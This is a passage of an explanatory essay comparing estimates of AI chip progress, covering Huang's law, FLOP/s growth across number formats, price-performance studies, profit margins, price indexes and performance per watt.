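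Even that rate includes the one-off jump from matrix units. The V100 was the first chip to have them, so a comparison that starts there leaves the jump out. Throughput rose 18-fold in seven years, from the V100's 125 teraFLOP/s to the B200's 2,250, or 51% a year. Because the B200 has two dies, the gain per die is ninefold, or 37% a year. Huang's 138% includes the short format, the matrix units and the second die, and a customer who runs a model in FP4 on a B200 does benefit from all three. The 37% rate matters more to someone who wants to know whether the improvement will continue.

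### Which gains can happen again

Chips have little room left to gain speed from smaller number formats. Going from FP32 to FP4 halved the number of bits three times, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. In a 4-bit integer format, rounding can already change a number by as much as 33%, according to Dally. He shows that a format with logarithmically spaced values reduces the largest error to 9%. Such formats could let more models run in four bits, but they don't double the speed of a chip that already supports FP4.

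Matrix instructions have also already delivered most of their possible gains. They reduced the energy overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to about a quarter of it. On Dally's figures, removing the rest would save only about a fifth of the total energy.

Chips could in principle make more use of sparsity. Dally suggests skipping more than half of the weights, as well as zeros in a model's intermediate results. But this only works if developers can build good models with that many zeros.

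Nvidia has also gained speed in short number formats by giving up speed in long ones. Its FP64 performance peaked with the H100 in 2022, and the B300 of 2025 has very few FP64 circuits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that AMD's best GPU of that year is 63 times as fast as the B300 in FP64. Nvidia could use the freed space for other circuits, but it can't repeat this gain because so few FP64 circuits are left to remove.

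Chip firms can keep adding dies for longer. A package with four dies could be almost twice as fast as one with two, but it would need roughly twice as much silicon. Manufacturing will also go on improving, though at the slow pace of recent process nodes.

The newest chips give some idea of how fast speed grows once the one-off gains are gone. Dense FP16 speed rose about fourfold between the H100 of 2022 and the Rubin of 2026, but Rubin has two dies, so speed per die doubled, which is 19% a year. In FP8, however, speed per die rose 4.4-fold, or 45% a year. Both chips have matrix units and FP8, so Nvidia evidently chose to focus on the formats that AI developers increasingly use. It may be too early to say that speed per die is levelling off in all formats.

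Merritt reports that Dally is confident Huang's law will continue. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates, because shorter number formats and multi-die packages may soon bring diminishing returns. The Chip Letter proposes a weaker version of the law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate. This seems the most reasonable of the three views, because two of Dally's largest factors are nearly exhausted and it isn't clear what would replace them.

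### The trend across 102 Nvidia GPUs

Huang's 2024 comparison used only five generations of chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues, a group at MIT, instead collected data on 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They took the peak speeds mainly from Nvidia's documents and fitted a curve of the form

Y = αe^(βt)

where Y is the speed and t is the year. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, ln Y = ln α + βt, and ordinary regression can then estimate its slope β. The yearly growth rate is e^β − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2/β. For FP16, β is about 0.48. Every GPU counts once, however many of them Nvidia sold.

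| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with many FP64 cores | 40% | 2.05 years |
| FP64 speed, GPUs with few FP64 cores | 20% | 3.79 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |

These speeds are for dense calculations. Including the speedup from sparsity raises growth to 73% for FP16 and 61% for FP32. The two FP64 rates are for different kinds of product. Nvidia builds some data-centre GPUs for scientific work and bases others on graphics designs, which hardly need FP64.

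The growth rate also depends on how researchers treat chips that lack a feature. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used FP32 speeds for the earlier ones, which is reasonable because those chips could do 16-bit work only at the FP32 rate. From 2017 they used the speed of the Tensor Cores, Nvidia's matrix units, wherever a GPU had them. The FP16 trend therefore includes two jumps, one from FP16 circuits and one from Tensor Cores, which together raised speed roughly tenfold.

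The slowest GPU in the dataset reached 0.35 teraFLOP/s in 2007, and the fastest reached 2,250 by 2025. That is growth of roughly 63% a year, almost the same as the fitted rate. Without the factor of ten, it would be roughly 43%.

Growth seems higher when only the fastest GPUs are counted. In a subset of 18 top models, chosen by year, FP16 speed rose by 69% a year. That is close to 62%, so whether one measures the best or typical products explains little of the disagreement over speed, at least within Nvidia's range.

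Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write the memory beside it, has grown much more slowly than computing speed. The first GPU in the dataset could do 4.5 operations in the time it took to load one byte, while recent top models can do up to 300 in FP16. A program that does fewer operations per byte leaves part of the chip idle, and adding Tensor Cores will not speed it up. Engineers call this problem the memory wall. Computing speed per unit of bandwidth grew by 32% a year in FP16, so the problem gets worse with most new generations.

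These speeds are all theoretical, and Nvidia calculates them from a "boost" clock rate that a GPU can sustain only for a limited time before overheating. Del Sozzo and colleagues also had to infer some values for the newest chips, because Nvidia now publishes less detail. This probably doesn't affect the long-run trend much, since the fastest chip in the dataset is over 6,000 times as fast as the slowest. It matters more for conclusions about the last two or three years.

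### Why Epoch AI found 36%

Rahman's figure also measures peak 16-bit speed, but it is much lower, partly because of the devices it covers. Epoch AI's dataset covered more than 170 accelerators from different vendors, including Google's TPUs. Epoch AI includes GPUs and TPUs that were used to train a notable model or that a major cloud company rents out for AI work, along with other hardware clearly made for AI.

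The other reason the estimates differ is that the researchers handled matrix units (Tensor Cores) differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined ordinary cores and Tensor Cores into one trend, using whichever was faster on each GPU. Epoch AI plotted them separately, and its 36% figure is for the 16-bit trend without Tensor Cores. Rahman mentions Tensor Cores as an additional improvement.

To see how the second choice affects the result, suppose that a firm releases one chip a year for eighteen years. Each chip is 30% faster than the last, but the tenth also gains matrix units, which make it and every later chip six times as fast as they would otherwise have been. A single regression through all eighteen chips gives a growth rate of 51% a year, while separate regressions for the chips with and without matrix units each give 30%. The sixfold jump is close to the real one from the P100 to the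 V100, so matrix units alone could plausibly explain much of the gap between 36% and 62%.

There are good arguments for both choices. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Epoch AI gives a lot of weight to devices that few people use, whereas Nvidia sells over 90% of data-centre GPUs. They also argue that ordinary cores and Tensor Cores belong in one trend because they share limited space on the die. A designer can remove one kind to make room for the other, as Nvidia did with FP64 circuits in the B300. People who train models nearly always use the faster units, so the combined trend describes the speed they could buy.

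One argument for Epoch AI's approach is that a wide set of devices shows the progress of the whole industry and doesn't depend on one firm's decisions. The set also includes TPUs, which matter a great deal for AI. Keeping the circuits separate makes it clear that matrix units were a single jump. A forecaster who extends the 62% trend implicitly assumes that something as useful as Tensor Cores will come along again. The 62% rate therefore better describes what happened to Nvidia's customers, but a rate nearer to 36% is probably safer to extrapolate.

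The Chip Letter reports that Epoch AI's estimate has since moved slightly, to 32% a year, or a doubling every two and a half years, using data from 2008 to 2025. A group of economists led by Martin Baily found even slower growth, 23% a year. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Baily's group included mobile, desktop and workstation GPUs and left out matrix units. Their measure seems suitable for the graphics cards in ordinary computers but poor for AI hardware.

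### Comparing number formats

Analysts who want to compare chips across formats need some way to weigh a 4-bit operation against a 16-bit one. Total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the US government uses in its export rules, multiplies the speed by the number of bits:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the peak number of dense multiply-adds per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in the format. Since 2 × M is the speed in teraFLOP/s, an H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840 in FP16 and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 in FP8. For a chip that supports several formats, the highest score counts.

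If halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, TPP stays the same, so a vendor can't raise a chip's score just by advertising a shorter format. That makes TPP a useful check on Huang's law. The B200 scores 36,000 on its FP16 speed, 106 times the P100's score of about 339 (21.2 × 16). The dense FP16 comparison gives the same ratio.

TPP rises when a vendor improves one format more than the others. The B300 reaches 14,000 teraFLOP/s in FP4 but only 4,500 in FP8, which give TPP scores of 56,000 and 36,000. Its TPP is 56% higher than the B200's, even though the top FP16 speed hasn't changed. Rubin has 8.8 times the TPP of the H100 but only four times its FP16 speed.

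TPP assumes that an operation's value is proportional to its number of bits, so one FP16 operation counts as much as four FP4 operations. This is a convenient compromise, but few users would value operations that way. If a model works just as well in FP4 as in FP16, an operation is worth the same in either format, and TPP understates the benefit of a fast FP4 chip by a factor of four. For a climate simulation that needs FP64, FP4 operations are worth nothing. TPP also doesn't reflect the size of the multipliers, which shrinks faster than the number of bits.

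### Peak speed and measured speed

A chip's peak speed is also a poor guide to how fast it will run a particular program. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, reports results from three tests, and the same machine can score very differently on each.

The main test, High Performance Linpack (HPL), uses FP64 arithmetic to solve a huge system of linear equations in which nearly all the coefficients are non-zero. A system of n equations has about n² coefficients but takes about ⅔n³ operations to solve, so the machine uses each number many times after loading it. HPL therefore suits fast processors. HPL-MxP solves a similar system but does most of the calculation in shorter formats, then corrects the answer to FP64 accuracy.

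The third test, High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), solves a system of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero, as is common in simulations of physical processes. The program does only about two operations with each nonzero coefficient it loads, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory.

China's LineShine and the American El Capitan ranked first and second on the June 2026 list. The table gives their results in petaFLOP/s. El Capitan's mixed-precision score comes from IT-Online, and the other figures come from TOP500.

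| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak, FP64 | 2,736 | 2,821 |
| HPL | 2,198 | 1,809 |
| HPL-MxP | 7,920 | 16,700 |
| HPCG | 22.0 | 17.4 |

LineShine's HPL and HPCG scores did not change in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The supercomputer reaches 80% of its theoretical peak in HPL but less than 1% in HPCG. Its best score is 360 times its worst, compared with about 960 times for El Capitan.

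The ranking of the two machines also depends on the test. LineShine is about 20% faster in HPL, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast in HPL-MxP. TOP500 attributes LineShine's modest gain from mixed precision to its use of only general-purpose processors. El Capitan has AMD accelerators with matrix units for low-precision number formats. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has the biggest gain on the list, running 24.4 times as fast in HPL-MxP as in HPL.

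Huang ignored the difference between formats when he presented a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in March 2024. According to NVIDIA's *GTC Wrap-Up*, he said there were perhaps three exaflop machines on the planet and called the rack "an exaflop AI system in one single rack". Those machines had reached an exaflop, or 1,000 petaFLOP/s, in FP64, while the rack's figure was for FP4. No Nvidia GPU in the dataset of Del Sozzo and colleagues exceeds 67 teraFLOP/s in FP64, so 72 of them would reach at most 4.8 petaFLOP/s, about 0.5% of an exaflop.

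Progress can also look much slower in a test that depends on memory, such as HPCG. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which came into use in 2020, has a quarter of El Capitan's speed in HPL. In HPCG, it scores 16.0 petaFLOP/s, 8% less than El Capitan and more than the American machine Frontier, which is three times as fast as Fugaku in HPL. For simulations that depend on memory in this way, the trend in memory bandwidth is a better guide to progress than any trend in FLOP/s.

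But measured speed can also improve faster than the specifications. Dally reports that better software alone made Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long it takes to train AI models. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had originally been, although its peak FP16 speed is only about three times the A100's.

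## How much more computation does a dollar buy each year?

AI chips have become more expensive as they have become faster. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch prices of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs rose 15% a year from 2007 to 2025. FP16 speed grew 62% a year, so speed per dollar grew 41% a year (1.62/1.15 = 1.41). Other estimates of growth in speed per dollar range from about 24% to 69% a year. Like the estimates of speed, they cover different chips and number formats, but they also use different kinds of price.

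### Which price to use

AI chips often have no list price, which would be the simplest price to use. Jensen Huang said that a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000 to $40,000. He later explained that the price would vary because Nvidia wouldn't sell just the chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Large customers also negotiate their own deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they couldn't find reliable launch prices.

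A transaction price is what customers pay. Epoch AI estimates it from reported deals, statements by executives and the value of orders. For the H100 it uses $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Small customers may pay more. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a study of AI training on academic budgets, lists September 2024 quotes of $30,000 for an H100 and $19,000 for the older A100. The A100 has about a third of the H100's FP16 speed, so at these prices it offered about half as much speed per dollar.

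For years Google and Amazon didn't sell the chips they design, so Epoch AI uses the procurement cost, which is what the two companies pay the firms that make the chips.

Many developers rent chips by the hour instead. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) found that the cheapest H100 in the cloud cost $4.76 an hour in May 2023. It put the minimum cost to an owner, for the chip and its electricity over five years, at about $1 an hour. At dense FP16 speed, a dollar buys up to 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP at the rental price and up to 3.6 × 10^18 at the owner's minimum cost. The difference covers servers, buildings, staff, idle hours and the cloud company's profit. Rents also depend on supply and demand. If the rent for an H100 halves because more of them are available, customers get twice as much computation per dollar from the same chip.

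Total cost of ownership covers everything an owner pays to buy and run a chip, including its share of servers, networking, buildings and electricity. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and everything else costs $20,000. A new chip is twice as fast and costs $45,000. Speed per dollar rises by 33% if we count only the price of the chip. If we count all costs, it rises by 54% if the other costs stay at $20,000, but by only 18% if they double because the new chip needs much more power and cooling.

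Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Converting old prices into 2025 dollars raises them, which makes progress look faster. Epoch AI's main estimate is 49% growth a year in 2025 dollars, or 45% without the adjustment. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for inflation, so the 45% is the figure to compare with their 41%.

### What the average dollar bought from 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's estimate comes from a 2026 study of 24 chips made by Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese firm Cambricon. It weights chips by sales and measures their performance by TPP, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The average dollar spent on chips bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%),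 or a doubling every 1.7 years.

Growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose at 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 offered 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91% more than those bought in 2024. From the first quarter to the last, growth averaged 40% a year. The fitted trend is steeper because its line starts well below the actual value for early 2023. I don't expect either rate to predict the next few years precisely, because the data cover only twelve quarters and one big change of product.

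| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Share of spending, early 2024 | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | 8% | 0% |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 | 72% | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | 0% | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | 0% | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | under 1% | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | 0% | 3% |
| Others | 2.4 | 20% | 15% |

Nearly all of the growth came from customers replacing one chip with another. The H100's falling price made it only slightly better value, and the study holds every other chip's price constant. The best value on offer also hardly changed. Google's TPU v6e already offered 5.7 times the H100's performance per dollar in the third quarter of 2024, and no chip in the study had beaten it by the end of 2025. Over the same period, the average for all purchases rose from 1.0 to 2.3.

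Export rules also affected the average performance per dollar. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US limits on sales to China, and its performance per dollar is less than a third of the H100's. Without the H20, the average for the third quarter of 2024 would have been 8% higher. H20 sales had ended by late 2025, which slightly raised the measured growth.

The number format matters more. The GB300's TPP comes from its FP4 speed, and chips of this generation score about a third less in FP8. Scored that way, the GB300 offers only 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than the older GB200 offers. Refitting the trend with this lower score lowers the estimated growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. The 49% figure is therefore too high for customers who can't use FP4.

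### Why the estimates differ

The table converts every estimate into growth in performance per dollar.

| Estimate | Growth per year | Choice behind the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 study | 49% | Weights chips by sales, starts in 2023, counts each chip's best format by TPP |
| Epoch AI, earlier studies | 30% | Counts many kinds of accelerator equally, keeps matrix units separate |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 | 41% | Covers only Nvidia data-centre GPUs, includes matrix units |
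| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 | 31% | Same GPUs, but without the gains from 16-bit formats |
| Zheng and colleagues, FP16 | 43% | Covers data-centre GPUs, includes matrix units |
| Zheng and colleagues, shortest format | 69% | Counts an FP4 operation as equal to an FP16 operation |
| Baily and colleagues | 24–32% | Includes GPUs for ordinary computers, leaves out matrix units |

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *To Store or To Regenerate?* that the cost of FP16 speed falls by 30% a year, and by 41% if each chip runs in its shortest number format. This means that speed per dollar grows by 43% and 69% a year, respectively. But their figures for chips with matrix units imply slower progress. The cost per teraFLOP/s fell from $92 for the V100 of 2017 to $18 for the B200 of 2024, so speed per dollar grew by 26% a year. The fitted rate is probably higher because their data also include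 the P100, which had no matrix units.

The seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar from the P100 to the H100 in Epoch AI's overview of AI chips also seems to come from using the shortest number format, FP8. In FP16, the H100 is about 47 times as fast as the P100 and six times as expensive, so a dollar buys only about eight times as much computation. Counting the H100's FP8 operations instead doubles that to about sixteen times. Over six years, an eightfold gain is 41% a year and a seventeenfold gain is 60%. According to the same overview, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year.

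Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Generative AI at the Crossroads* that the price of a teraFLOP/s falls by about 24% a year. If that is an ordinary percentage, speed per dollar grows by 32% a year. However, Del Sozzo and colleagues report that the same study found speed growing by 23% and prices falling by 1%, which means speed per dollar grows by only 24%. The mismatch may arise because economists often use logarithmic rates, which can be added together.

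Estimates of growth in speed per dollar agree more closely than estimates of growth in speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that FP32 speed grew 51% a year, while Epoch AI's earlier work found 28%, but their per-dollar rates were 31% and 30% respectively. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs improved faster than the wider set of accelerators, but their prices also rose faster. Within Nvidia's range, the top models gained slightly less speed per dollar than the rest because their prices rose 23% a year.

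All of these estimates count operations, but memory has improved much more slowly. Across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, a dollar bought about 9% more memory and 8% more memory bandwidth each year. A customer whose programs spend most of their time waiting for data would therefore have gained little from the 41% growth in FP16 speed per dollar.

### How profit margins affect the comparison

According to Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Nvidia's GB300 offers 2.3 times. But the TPU figure is based on Google's procurement cost, while the GB300 figure is based on a sale price that includes Nvidia's profit.

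A firm's gross margin is the share of its revenue left after production costs. If the margin is m, production costs are 1 − m of the price, so

performance per dollar of production cost = performance per dollar of price / (1 − m)

Live in the Future's *Nvidia's 75% Gross Margin Created 8 Custom Chip Programs* gives Nvidia's reported gross margin as 75%. If that applied to the GB300, its production cost would be a quarter of its price. At that cost, it would offer 9.3 times the H100's performance per dollar (2.33/0.25), well above the TPU's 5.9 times.

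This doesn't prove that the GB300 costs less to make per unit of performance. Nvidia's margin covers all its products, including networking equipment and whole systems, and the GB300's margin could be quite different. Google's procurement cost also includes its manufacturing partners' profit, which the GB300 calculation leaves out. Neither figure includes the cost of designing the chip or writing its software. The GB300's score also depends on FP4. In FP8, the same calculation gives about 6.0, almost the same as the TPU's.

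The TPU v6e would offer about the same performance per dollar as the GB300 if Google sold it at a gross margin of 60%, and less at 75%. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs to outside customers, and Epoch AI plans to use the average price that all TPU customers pay. The measured price-performance of TPUs could then fall even if the chips hadn't changed.

Using procurement costs makes the average look better, but it doesn't seem to explain the average's growth from 2023 to 2025. The Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately improved by an average of 46% a year from the first quarter to the last, compared with 40% for all chips.

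Changes in profit margins can alter the trend in performance per dollar. SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on the H100 above 85%. If the margin was 85% on the H100 and 75% on the GB300, performance per dollar of production cost rose only 1.4-fold from the first to the second, compared with 2.3-fold at sale prices. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, since the first is for a chip and the second is for a company. Still, part of the apparent technical progress could be due to Nvidia taking a smaller share of the price.

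Making transistors accounts for little of the B200's price. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates a chip-level margin of about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory costs $2,900 and advanced packaging $1,100. The two dies that do the calculations cost under $960, which is less than 15% of the production cost and at most 3% of the price. If the cost per transistor doubled and Nvidia passed on the increase, the B200's price would rise by about 3%. This helps explain why price-performance kept improving while transistors stopped getting much cheaper.

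The estimated 80% margin is higher than Nvidia's reported margin partly because, as Epoch AI notes, most Blackwell revenue comes from larger systems, which probably have lower margins. The estimate also leaves out research and software costs.

### How Intel's prices hid its progress

A vendor's pricing can also make progress seem to stop, as it did in official statistics on Intel's processors in the 2000s and 2010s. The US Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices producers charge, follows each model's price from one period to the next and averages the changes. Economists call this a matched-model index.

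The method works well if old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive. Suppose Intel sells a chip for $200 and a year later launches one that is twice as fast for the same price. If Intel cuts the old chip to $100, the index falls by half, which matches the fall in the cost of performance. But if Intel leaves the old chip at $200, the index doesn't move, even though a dollar now buys twice as much performance.

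Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the list price of every desktop processor it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch. It did so for only about 20% of those launched from 2010 to 2012. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Intel had decided to earn more from its older chips or was giving large customers discounts that didn't appear on the list.

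To avoid the problem, they used a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a given level of quality changes, even if no single model stays on sale. For each pair of neighbouring years, they fitted the equation

ln P = a + b ln S + dD

P is the price of a chip, S is its score on a standard set of programs, and D is 0 in the first year and 1 in the second. The coefficient d gives the change in the natural log of price between the two years for chips with the same score. Between 2011 and 2012 it was −0.45, which means the price fell by about 36%. The estimate uses only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, because list prices for older chips were less likely to match what customers paid.

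From 2009 to 2013, a price index for Intel chips that measured quality by test scores fell by 42% a year, while the official index fell by 6%. Performance per dollar therefore grew by 72% a year according to the first index and 6% according to the second. Replacing the test scores with technical features such as clock speed and the number of cores reduced the fall from 42% to 14% a year. Clock speeds had stopped rising, but Intel was making its chips faster in other ways.

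Flamm (2021) disagreed in *Measuring Moore's Law*, where his own hedonic index fell by only about 3% a year from late 2010 to mid-2014. He argued that a single performance score isn't enough, because features that make a chip more expensive to produce can affect its price even if customers care only about speed. In a simulation where the true price fell by $10, a model that used only speed estimated a fall of $75.

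Flamm's objection is serious, but his index may have the opposite problem. It includes a separate term for each family of chip designs. If a new family offers much more performance at the same price, that term can absorb the improvement. The index would then mostly reflect price changes within families, much like a matched-model index.

The 42% is also open to doubt, because Byrne and colleagues had test scores for only about half of the chips, and launch prices fell much more for those chips than for the rest. But they found that performance rose by an average of 29% a year from 2004 to 2013, which would have cut the cost of performance by 22% a year even if launch prices had stayed the same. The official index therefore probably missed a lot of progress, though perhaps less than they estimated.

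AI chips could cause the same problem. The price of an H100 fell from $30,000 to $26,000 in two years, or about 7% a year. A matched-model index that followed only the H100 would show only that fall. Epoch AI's figure of 45% annual growth in performance per dollar, before adjusting for inflation, corresponds to a 31% annual fall in the cost of performance. This fall is larger because it includes customers' switch to newer chips.

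The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' price index for computers, part of its *Gross domestic purchases* series, barely changed from 2021 to 2025, falling from 95.7 to 95.3. The index covers computers in general, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. Intel's history is also a reason not to treat a flat index as proof that hardware has stopped improving.

### Memory prices and rents in 2026

Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.9% in the first quarter of 2026, after falling slightly at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* series. Counterpoint Research links the rise in consumer computer prices to a shortage of memory chips caused by investment in AI. It was the second time in 15 years that these prices had risen year on year, and the first was during the Covid-19 pandemic.

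AI chips need a lot of memory, which is scarce. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70% of the world's DRAM, the memory used in both computers and AI chips, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Fed describes high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor, as an increasingly binding constraint as AI models grow. Epoch AI reports that a senior Micron executive called the gap between supply and demand in December 2025 the most significant he had seen in 25 years.

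Epoch AI's cost breakdown of the B200 shows roughly how more expensive memory could affect price-performance. If the price of its memory doubled, the production cost would rise from $6,400 to $9,300. Nvidia could add only that $2,900 to a price of $32,000, which would reduce performance per dollar by 8%. But if it kept its margin at 80%, the price would rise to $46,500 and performance per dollar would fall by 31%, cancelling almost a year of growth at 49%.

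The 49% doesn't yet reflect any of this because the sales data behind it end in 2025, though Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave it as the current rate in November 2026. New chips may make up for more expensive memory. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) expect Nvidia's Rubin to bring a large jump in performance relative to its total cost of ownership. They also ask whether users, cloud companies, AI labs, memory makers or Nvidia will benefit. If memory makers and Nvidia raise their prices enough, customers could see little of the improvement.

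Rents can move differently from purchase prices. Leaders at most major AI companies say they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's November overview. When chips are scarce, cloud companies can charge more for chips they already own. If the rent for an H100 rose from $2.00 to $2.50 an hour, a customer would get 20% less computation per dollar, while an index of purchase prices would show no change.

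## What do performance per watt and cost per token measure?

Performance per watt is the amount of computing a machine does for the power it draws. Cost per token is what its owner pays to generate one token of a model's output. Both matter more as data centres run short of electricity and spend more of their time running trained models. They can also produce far higher growth figures than the metrics covered so far. In 2026 Jensen Huang said one generation of Nvidia's systems had improved performance per watt by 35 to 50 times, whereas the efficiency of AI chips has been growing by roughly 40–55% a year.

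### Dennard scaling and Koomey's law

For about three decades, chips became more efficient almost automatically as transistors shrank. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is roughly proportional to

E = CV²

Here C is the capacitance, the charge the transistor and its wiring hold per volt, and V is the supply voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k and lower the voltage by the same factor, C falls by a factor of k and V² by k², so each switch takes 1/k³ as much energy. The smaller transistor can also switch k times as often, so its power use falls by a factor of k². The same area fits k² times as many transistors, so the power per square millimetre doesn't change. With k = 1.4, each generation brought twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, so about 2.8 times as many operations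 for the same power.

Dennard scaling ended around 2005, when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor turns on only above a threshold voltage, which has to fall along with the supply voltage or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor with a low threshold leaks current when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt the threshold drops. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 cuts the energy per switching event only by the same factor. Twice as many transistors at the same clock speed then use about 1.4 times as much power in the same area, which makes the chip harder to cool.

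Jonathan Koomey and his colleagues found that the number of calculations whole computers could do per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend known as Koomey's law. That is growth of about 55% a year. Later work put the doubling time after 2000 at about 2.6 years, or 31% a year. GPU efficiency seems to have improved more slowly still. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019), which covers more than 4,000 products, found that it doubled roughly every three to four years, or 19–26% a year.

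### How fast AI chips are becoming more efficient

More recent estimates for AI chips are higher. Zheng and colleagues found that energy per operation fell by 31% a year in FP16 and by 42% a year at each chip's lowest precision. One watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt is the same as FLOP per joule, and these declines correspond to annual gains in performance per watt of 45% (1/0.69 ≈ 1.45) and 72% (1/0.58 ≈ 1.72).

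| Estimate | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top Nvidia GPUs, FP16 | 55% | 1.6 years |
| Rahman, leading GPUs and TPUs, FP16 | 40% | 2 years |
| Zheng and colleagues, FP16 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Zheng and colleagues, lowest precision | 72% | 1.3 years |

The 55% annual growth in performance per watt reported by Del Sozzo and colleagues is close to their growth rate for speed because power consumption rose slowly. Among the top GPUs, speed grew 69% a year, while rated power grew 8.6% a year, from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Across all 102 GPUs, rated power grew 4.6% a year. A standard plug-in card can draw about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs are rated between 200 and 300 watts.

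The doubling time for the top GPUs, 1.57 years, happens to match the one Koomey originally found. But the trend includes the one-off jump from matrix units, so the match doesn't mean that the conditions of Dennard's era have returned. According to Zheng and colleagues, a trillion FP16 operations took 14.14 joules on the P100 of 2016, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200 of 2024. Efficiency therefore grew by 82% a year in the first four years, when Nvidia added matrix units, and by 31% a year in the next four. The second rate is about the same as Koomey's law after 2000.

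*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) covers chips from several firms. The most efficient was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 teraFLOP/s per watt, ahead of Nvidia's H100 at 1.4. Its 40% estimate predates the Blackwell generation. The estimate probably differs from the 55% because of the choice of devices, much as the estimates of speed do.

Whether a new chip is more efficient than the old one can depend on the number format. The B300 has the same FP16 speed as the B200 but is rated at 1,100 watts instead of 1,000, so it is 9% less efficient in FP16, though about 40% more efficient in FP4. Memory bandwidth per watt has grown more slowly than performance per watt in either format, at 19% a year among the top GPUs.

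### Rated power and site power

These estimates all use thermal design power (TDP), the amount of heat that the manufacturer tells customers to plan for. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a textbook that puts TDP at about two-thirds of a chip's maximum power draw, so it is neither the peak nor the average. The estimates also use the chip's theoretical peak speed. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 1,000 teraFLOP/s and a TDP of 700 watts, but reaches 400 teraFLOP/s and draws 600 watts on a real training job. Its efficiency is 1.43 teraFLOP/s per watt by this calculation, but 0.67 on the job. The error does not affect the growth rate if it is proportionally the same for every chip, but none of these studies measured whether it is.

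A data centre also needs power for ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Operators describe part of this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. Suppose an old chip draws 1,000 watts, the equipment around it draws 400, and the PUE is 1.2. The site then needs 1,680 watts per chip. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast and draws 1,500 watts, and the equipment around it draws 500. Performance per watt rises by 33% for the chip and by 40% for the site. If better cooling also cuts the PUE to 1.1, the gain for the site is 53%.

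Site-level figures can improve without any change in the chips. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* describes power-management technology that lets an operator install up to 40% more GPUs within the same power budget. This is useful to the operator, but it isn't progress in semiconductors.

### How far efficiency can still rise

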